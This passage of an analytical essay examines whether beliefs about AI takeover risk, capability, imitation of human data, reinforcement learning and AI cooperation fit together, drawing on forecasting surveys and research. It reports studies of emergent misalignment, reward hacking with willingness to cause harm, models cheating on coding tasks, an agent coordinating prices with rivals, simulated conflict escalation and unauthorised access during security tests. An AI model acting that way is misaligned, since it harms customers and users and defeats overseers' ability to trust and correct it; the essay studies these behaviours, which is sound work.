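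| **Transformative potential not taken seriously** | No position described | Existing institutions should stay as they are, and AI should fit around them |

They put many AI company leaders in the top left, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who share the leaders' view of AI's power and so focus on slowing AI down. Their bottom right quadrant contains people who work to limit adoption and protect existing professions. They place themselves in the top right, where they say far fewer people are thinking than in the other quadrants. They believe this has polarised the debate between people who take the technology seriously and people who take the bottlenecks seriously.

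This is an impression, much like Heninger's impression that people's answers about AI doom go together. The authors also have a reason to stress the gap, since they are announcing a new research organisation to fill it, though they acknowledge that others already work there. A survey could test the claim by asking the same people about both axes. If 60% took AI's potential seriously, 50% took the bottlenecks seriously and the two answers were unrelated, 30% of respondents should fall in the top right. A much smaller share would support the claim.

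A small share would not prove that anyone was reasoning badly. A person who expects AI to outperform people at every task, including reforming institutions, can consistently doubt that bottlenecks will last, and so belongs in the top left. The position is harder to defend for someone who expects AI only to match skilled people at technical work, because they have good reason to expect powerful attacks soon but little reason to expect hospitals to change their procedures as quickly.

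## Does learning from human data make AI both safer and more limited?

Language models begin by learning from human writing, and people draw two conclusions from this. One is that AI absorbs human values along with human language, so it is unlikely to turn against us. The other is that AI can't become much better than the people it imitates. Such a limit on the abilities a training method can produce is called a capability ceiling. Someone who relies on imitation to keep AI safe should therefore also expect fewer cures and inventions from it, unless they have a separate reason to expect more.

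### What a model learns by predicting text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a story to illustrate what a model has to learn in pretraining to predict text. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Similarly, predicting the next line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic, and predicting an angry reply on a forum takes some grasp of what makes people angry.

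Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, which they call personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This would explain some odd slips, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar.

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* is hopeful that learning from human data makes AI safer. People who worried about AI in the past assumed that designers would specify a goal, or let a system learn one from scratch by pursuing a reward. Developers instead built systems that imitate people, so the systems absorb values from human text. agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, is fairly but not fully convinced that operator alignment is already happening, and describes current systems as really nice and somewhat naive. An early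 statement of the idea, *Alignment By Default*, gave it only about a 10% chance.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. A model can't copy valuable new theorems or technologies because nobody has written them down yet.

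Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of AI takeover is 2% and the chance of vastly superhuman science is 10% if imitation remains the main influence on advanced AI. Suppose also that these rise to 20% and 80% if something else becomes the main influence. Someone who is 80% sure that imitation will remain the main influence should then put takeover at 5.6% and superhuman science at 24%. Someone who is only 20% sure should put them at about 16% and 66%.

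Anyone who wants to combine the 5.6% with the 66% has to change one of the assumptions. For example, they could be 20% sure that imitation will remain the main influence and put the risk of takeover if it doesn't at 6.5% instead of 20%. But they can't defend the 6.5% by pointing out that AI learns from people, because that figure applies to the futures in which something else matters more.

### The villains in the text

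A model that can predict a kind person's next words can usually predict a cruel person's too, because human writing includes many liars, swindlers and conquerors. A model can also understand human values well enough to predict them without acting on them.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model can take on the wrong character surprisingly easily. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the new training data contained nothing like that. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

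The misalignment rate depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers had chosen for producing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The team compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining documents, the pattern tends to appear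 with quotations from morally questionable characters.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would give each reply. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on such replies makes the assistant more like that sort of person. When researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the broad misalignment did not appear, presumably because a helpful person would also write insecure code if asked to. These experiments support the idea that models take their characters from human text, but they undermine the hope that those characters will be good.

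The more easily developers can prevent the effect, the less the experiments should raise an estimate of takeover risk. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. In the affected runs, models had learned 93% of the new skill on average before any misalignment appeared, so stopping training earlier often avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples.

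Other results are less reassuring. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four model families it tested less aligned, including a newer one with 397 billion weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. They appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt suggested a coding task. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have thought that the harmless conversations had solved the problem.

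Human writing also contains many stories about AI that turns against people. Researchers once started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in the assistant's later training rewarded this goal. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that such stories could be self-fulfilling. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So developers can improve a model's character through its pretraining data, but they have to choose that data deliberately.

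### Students who beat their teachers

Even a model that only imitates people can outperform them, which is an exception to the argument for a ceiling. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models only to predict the next character in records of online chess games, without showing them a board or the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player they had imitated.

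They did this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable option nearly every time. Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that imitates them faithfully will also choose the best move 40% of the time. But a model that always picks the most common move will get this position right every time, because the players' mistakes are split among six different moves.

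Voting doesn't help with mistakes that most people share. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. This may be why the third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Its training games were less varied, which suggests that the players' mistakes were less random. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence that a model produced new solutions that human experts could not have devised.

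Silver and Sutton make a similar point about science. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and averaging the ideas of that time would never have led it to Newton's mechanics. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

Reinforcement learning lets an AI system do something similar. On a checkable task, a program scores the result, for example by verifying a proof or testing software, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score does not depend on whether a person would have thought of the method. The chess and Go program AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play both games. AlphaProof began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard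 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The 2026 results in mathematics went beyond what people had achieved. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

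These models also started from human text, so starting there does not impose a general limit on AI ability. But mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check formal proofs. AI may remain more limited in fields where nobody can score a result quickly, which would fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended work.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens both conclusions

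Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to preserve both the safety and the limits of learning from human data. A person who judges plans before anyone carries them out can reject a cruel one, but may also reject a brilliant one because it looks strange. Silver and Sutton say that relying on such judgements usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, since a system can't discover strategies that its judges don't appreciate.

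They propose rewarding systems for the measured results of their actions instead. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a science system's on the strength of a new material. The health assistant might then find an exercise plan that no doctor would have suggested. It might also learn to recommend sedatives, which would earn reward too because they also lower the heart rate. This training can therefore take a system beyond human ability while giving us less reason to expect it to behave like a human.

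Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of the safety risks of relying less on human data. Systems that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. But Silver and Sutton expect some safety benefits. A system that learns from experience could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Physical experiments also take time, which may slow any self-improvement that depends on them.

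People can correct a faulty reward only while they can recognise the mistake and the system lets them fix it. The delay from physical experiments would protect people less in software and mathematics, where a system can test thousands of ideas without any such experiments. So these benefits are most convincing for slow, visible work such as drug development, and least convincing where AI has improved fastest.

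### Can a human-like character survive the training?

Someone who expects superhuman AI to be safe can reply that reinforcement learning adds skills to a character without replacing it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic support this view by arguing that training tends to reuse what a network already contains, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. If a network can already imitate a helpful expert, making that expert more skilful is easier than building a new agent.

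They add that they did not notice their theory becoming less accurate as companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, though this is only an impression and they did not measure it. They also expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any human-like character. That is possible in principle, because game-playing networks have reached superhuman skill without any human examples.

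Several studies find that the effects of earlier training last. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open reward models, which supply scores during training from human feedback, and found that they inherit values from the language models they are built from. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that values researchers had instilled midway through training survived later training in coding better than they survived later training in helpfulness.

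*Where do LLM values come from* followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of its training. Its values changed most while it was learning from example answers and from preferences between answers, and less during reinforcement learning. But this is a small model, and a leading laboratory might use far more reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about training at the largest scale.

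Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested a larger amount in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Anthropic model in 80 environments where it could get a high score by cheating, known as reward hacking. The model became willing to cause serious harm in simulations if that would raise its score. Yet it appeared aligned in tests with no clear score to maximise, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or wanted rewards beyond the current task.

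This result is a problem for anyone who infers safety from how pleasant models are in conversation, because the model in this experiment would have seemed pleasant too. But it is also weaker evidence of takeover risk than it may appear, because a system that pursues only a high score on its current task has less reason to seize lasting control than one with long-term goals. This difference would shrink if developers gave systems months-long tasks and rewarded them for gaining money or influence.

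Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got a milder result with two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. Both learned to cheat on coding tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But neither showed much misalignment outside such tasks, even though both become broadly misaligned if researchers fine-tune them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks without changing character, but they can't rule out that longer or better training would have changed the models more.

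The difference between these experiments may come from the models, the tasks or the amount of training, and nobody has yet varied one of these while holding the others fixed. Real incidents fall between these results. Anthropic investigated four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and found recklessness and biased reasoning but no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

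Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's character. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded good behaviour in realistic situations as a small part of a larger training programme, and found that alignment also improved in unrelated situations. The effect on safety therefore depends on what developers reward. A laboratory could reward a model for correct proofs and for honesty in the same training run, but the judge of honesty may miss some errors, unlike the proof checker, which will catch them all.

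### Which beliefs fit together?

Someone who expects human data to remain the main influence on AI can consistently believe that takeover risk is low and benefits will be modest. After the mathematical results of 2026, that person has to claim that human data limits AI only in work that is hard to check, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. They also have to assume that developers can keep selecting good characters from human text.

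Low takeover risk and vastly superhuman results are also consistent, but only if something besides imitation helps keep AI safe. A good character might survive far more reinforcement learning than researchers have tested if developers reward honesty and remove most opportunities to cheat. Or people might monitor and restrict AI systems well enough to contain bad ones. If the systems are safe because they reliably do what their operators want, the risk of misuse may rise for the reasons given earlier.

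Someone who gives takeover a high probability and also expects vastly superhuman abilities can argue that reinforcement learning removes both the limit on ability and the humanlike character that come from learning from human data. They need to explain why that character would not survive, and why training would produce lasting ambitions when the models' cheating was mostly aimed at a good score on the task at hand. They should also be careful about expecting large benefits, since a takeover could happen before AI delivers the cures.

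Someone can even think AI takeover is likely while believing that AI will never be much smarter than people. Humans have seized power with human abilities, and an AI that wanted power as much as a human conqueror could run as thousands of copies that work day and night. This view assumes that numbers and speed are enough to defeat everyone else. Anyone who holds it also needs a reason to think the same numbers and speed would not produce great benefits. One possible reason is that trials and approvals slow down a new medicine but not a coup.

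## Does AI's skill at cooperation help humans or help AIs collude?

Thousands of AI copies could overpower people only if they worked together. To do so, they would need the same skills that people lack when a ceasefire fails or a fishing agreement collapses. Someone who expects AI systems to become excellent at cooperating therefore has reason to worry more about collusion among them and less about conflict. That person may also have reason to worry less about conflict among humans, if people can use the same systems to reach their own agreements.

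*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed a research programme on the subject, divides the relevant abilities into understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. It warns that many of them are also useful for coercion and for cooperation at other people's expense. Some examples:

| Ability | Helpful use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a deal that both sides accept | Two countries agree on a border | Two sellers divide a market between them |
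| Making a credible commitment | A government promises not to rearm | A blackmailer makes a threat |
| Verifying what others do | Inspectors count missiles | A cartel catches a member that cuts prices |
| Sharing information | Hospitals warn each other about an infection | Bidders in an auction reveal their bids to each other |

Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason. A promise can do harm even when it is kept, since ransomware works better if victims can be sure they will get their data back once they pay.

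### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an extreme case in which each side can see exactly how the other makes decisions. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so two players who meet once and care only about their own score will both defect. Each then gets 1, although both would have gotten 2 by cooperating.

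In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Other writers had described the same program as early as 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

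This form of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the other program will defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this problem with programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses in detail a later program of this type, which cooperates only if it finds a proof under a set length that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program, because no valid proof shows that a defector will cooperate.

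Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, so the programs find it and cooperate.

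The players' scores don't measure how their cooperation affects anyone else. If the players are countries and cooperating means not building missiles, their neighbours benefit too. The same programs would also work for shops that cooperate by keeping prices high, in which case each shop gains 1 while their customers might lose 3 between them.

AI systems in use today seldom see each other's inner workings, so Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs with only partial information about each other. In their simulations, more transparency led to more cooperation. Most results on this kind of mutual transparency are still theoretical, as Hammond and colleagues note, but the evidence on pricing is more practical.

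### Collusion by pricing algorithms

Sellers who meet every day can cooperate without reading each other's code, because each can punish the other the next day. Suppose the two shops play the game above every day, and each switches to low prices for good once the other undercuts it. A shop that undercuts then gains 1 today but loses 1 on every later day. If the shop values each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if δ is at least ½, so only sellers who are patient enough can keep prices high this way.

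*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude by themselves. It used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation. Two such programs set prices in a simulated market. They knew nothing about the market at first, could not communicate, and had no instructions to collude. They earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition.

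High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million, which presumably earned neither seller anything. But Calvano and colleagues also found that if one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while before gradually returning to the high price. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or removed their memory, most of the extra profit disappeared, as the theory predicts.

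These programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers also replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then set higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about price wars was partly responsible for the high prices.

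Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. The agents' average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

In the same month, Andon Labs reported a more blatant case from Vending-Bench, its test of how well models run a simulated business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

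There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to an earlier working paper version of the study, in markets with only two stations, profit margins rose by 28% where both adopted the software and did not change where only one did. The researchers had to infer who had adopted it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, but the difference is hard to explain by better demand forecasting, which should also help a single adopter.

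### How robust is the collusion?

*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that AI will make collusion far more stable. Human cartels break down because managers forget, lose their tempers or can't follow complicated data, and AI agents have none of these weaknesses. If this were right, a pessimist could expect almost perfect coordination among AI sellers.

Experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest otherwise. The researchers had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 compete under different conditions and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

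| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Models of different sizes still colluded, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed. But collusion nearly vanished with five sellers, even though all five used the same model and had the same aims, so perfect memory and a lack of temper were evidently not enough to sustain it.

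How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and revised their pricing plan less often, moved towards competitive prices when they competed with each other. When the researchers mixed the two types, one agent sometimes set a high price that the other regularly undercut, and both still charged more than their costs.

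All these agents were told to make a profit for their owners, and they did. They harmed customers but remained aligned with their operators. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can help firms collude against the public. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will collude against the firms that run them, because that would require the systems to share a goal their operators don't have.

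AI systems that collude on prices won't necessarily avoid conflict in other settings. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. In another study they cite, repeated play and self-criticism made models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation. Someone who fears both AI collusion and AI conflict can point to these results, because the same systems may cooperate well in some situations and badly in others.

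Some dangers among AI systems involve neither collusion nor conflict. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms that reacted to each other's sales made the fall worse, though later studies concluded that they didn't start it. Better communication between the algorithms might have limited the fall or spread the selling faster. Hammond and colleagues list such feedback loops among seven factors that make groups of AI systems risky, alongside private information, network effects and weak security.

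### AI as a mediator

The best-known test of whether AI can help humans cooperate is Tessler et al. (2024), *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The team built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with people in the United Kingdom who disagreed about social and political questions.

Each participant first wrote an opinion. The AI used these opinions to draft statements that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticised a draft, and the AI revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased, even though training the AI to maximise the group's approval might have rewarded vague or one-sided statements. The AI also gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of simply siding with the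 majority. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when participants only shared their opinions with each other.

This benefit comes from the ability to find terms that everyone will accept, which a cartel also needs. But agreeing on a paragraph is much easier than agreeing to give up territory or weapons. The participants risked nothing by endorsing a statement, and nobody had to check whether the others kept to it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation, despite much speculation.

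Negotiations between states raise two further problems, which Hammond and colleagues identify as major causes of damaging conflict. Each side is uncertain about the other, and neither can credibly commit to keeping its word. To see how uncertainty can prevent a deal, suppose two states dispute land worth 100 to each of them, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. If both know that they are equally strong, each expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gave each at least 30. But if each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to gain 80 − 20 = 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

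The states could correct their mistake by showing each other their weapons, but this would also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. A human inspector can't choose to forget a secret, but Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing whatever people showed it. Such a system might be able to examine both arsenals, report only the balance of forces, and delete the rest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions related tools, such as trusted hardware that can verify observations. These are proposals, so there is much less evidence that AI can help verify treaties than that it can help fix prices.

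### What could make the effects unequal?

A pessimist who expects AI systems to coordinate flawlessly with each other, but not to help people coordinate at all, has to explain why. So does an optimist who expects AI mediators to prevent wars but thinks AI sellers will never collude.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* hypothesises that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall, which favours the optimist. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out because each side's gains offset the other's. But the hypothesis depends on the increases being broadly distributed. If AI systems became far better at making deals with each other while people did not, humanity would be left out, like the customers of a cartel. A pessimist therefore needs a reason to expect such a gap.

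One possible reason is that copies of the same model are more alike than rival governments are. An AI system that faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Governments can't assume this about each other. But two copies that work for competing firms still have different goals if each reliably serves its operator. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a difference in patience weakened collusion more than a difference in model size did.

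If the copies do share a goal of their own, such as gaining power, they aren't rivals, so they need little skill at striking deals. The pessimist's argument then depends more on a failure of alignment than on advances in cooperation. The shared goal also gives the pessimist a reason to lower their estimate of conflict between copies, though not between different models.

Trust may be a bigger obstacle for people. A government that lets an AI mediator see its secrets has to believe that the system will erase them and won't favour the country that built it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a reply to Tessler et al. on BLOG@CACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, which a well-written statement can't replace. The programs in Tennenholtz's game don't need such trust because they can read each other's code. If future AI systems could reliably inspect each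 other but people still couldn't understand them, the pessimist would have a strong case. At present, though, AI agents face much the same problem as people, since they usually can't see the weights of another company's model and may know only which company made it.

Finally, states may not want an agreement. Suppose one state's ruler expects a war to rally the public, and values this at 50. Even with accurate information about both armies, this ruler expects 80 from war and the other state expects 30, so no division of the land can satisfy both, and a mediator has no deal to find. Two sellers, by contrast, can nearly always gain by raising prices together. This supports the view that AI will help cartels more than it helps peace, but only for disputes in which a leader gains from fighting. In many other disputes, both sides would be glad to avoid the losses of war.

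An optimist can answer that people have some control over where AI systems cooperate. Competition authorities can punish price-fixing, while few people want to ban peace treaties. Regulators could also limit how much competing sellers' agents learn about each other, which weakened collusion in the experiments, while governments could give a shared inspection system more access than they would give a human inspector. This would let people benefit from AI's skill at cooperation with less collusion. But someone has to impose the limits, because the companies that set up the pricing agents profit from high prices.

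## Do people's estimates of AI risks rise and fall together?

In each of the five pairs, raising one estimate gives a person some reason to lower the other. Logic can't show whether people do this, and Heninger had no good evidence for the impression that many don't. Forecasting tournaments and opinion surveys provide some evidence, but nearly all of it comes from projects with other aims.

### Forecasts of unrelated catastrophes

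In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 169 people, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on a particular danger, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They gave probabilities for disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading each other.

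People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for the other two dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calls the estimates "highly correlated across topics" but gives no coefficient, so the strength of the correlation is unclear.

These estimates are compatible, since a nuclear war does not rule out a pandemic. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly could reasonably give higher estimates for all three risks. But the correlation suggests that estimates of AI risk partly reflect something that has little to do with AI. If so, estimates of different AI risks should also correlate, even if the person giving them has never thought about how one risk affects the other.

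Part of the correlation may come from pooling experts with superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Suppose every expert gave a few percent to each danger and every superforecaster gave a fraction of a percent, with no pattern inside either group. The pooled estimates would still correlate, because someone who gave a high number for AI would probably be an expert, and so would have given higher numbers for the other dangers too. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters), according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes under the announcement. Worry about AI and engineered pandemics is common in that movement.

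We can't yet tell whether the pessimistic or the optimistic forecasters were better informed. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

### Sceptics who do not rate everything low

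In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

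| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |

The groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points, or a factor of more than 160. When the question covered a thousand years and a broader list of bad outcomes, the gap shrank to 10 points. The sceptics expected very capable AI within the century and thought there was a substantial chance that it would eventually go badly, so they were not simply giving a low answer to every worrying question. Many considered even their own figures for existential risk worryingly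 high.

The two groups might agree less about the long run than their similar totals suggest. The thousand-year question covered extinction, large declines in population and very low well-being, so two people can answer 30% and 40% while expecting different outcomes. The institute also acknowledges that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

The project can't measure how common bundling is, because the organisers chose people for their disagreement about AI, and such a sample is a poor guide to how estimates go together in everyone else. The medians also don't show how each person's answers fitted together. A sceptic who gave 50% to the long-run harms might also have given the lowest figure for 2100.

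Beliefs about capability do affect some estimates, though. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in 2022 more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters in the beliefs of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Experts who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn misbehaving systems off, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. In the other cluster, experts who expected advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation tended to think that technical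 researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Most of this is what a consistent person would believe. A tool without goals has no reason to resist being turned off, so someone who accepts the first statement should usually accept the second. Whether it is also consistent to call the risks overstated depends on which risks respondents had in mind. An obedient tool is less likely to seize power, but for the reasons given in the discussion of misuse, it may be more useful to a dictator or a terrorist. People in the tool cluster were consistent if they took "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" to mean only AI takeover. If they also counted misuse, they were dismissing risks that their view of AI should have made them take more seriously. The wording allows both readings, and no other statement covered misuse or concentrated power.

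The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people overstate such risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated, but people who gave both are hard to place in either camp.

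Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. If experts with strong views were more likely to reply, the sample contains too many people from both ends of the debate, which would make the correlations look stronger than they are among experts in general. Only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

People who explain their views on AI at length sometimes mix optimism and pessimism. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the conclusions about existential risk, 51% were pessimistic, compared with 30% for jobs and 30% for human relationships. A few guests drew both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about the same risk. These percentages count conclusions rather than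 guests, so they don't show whether the guests who feared extinction also feared for jobs.

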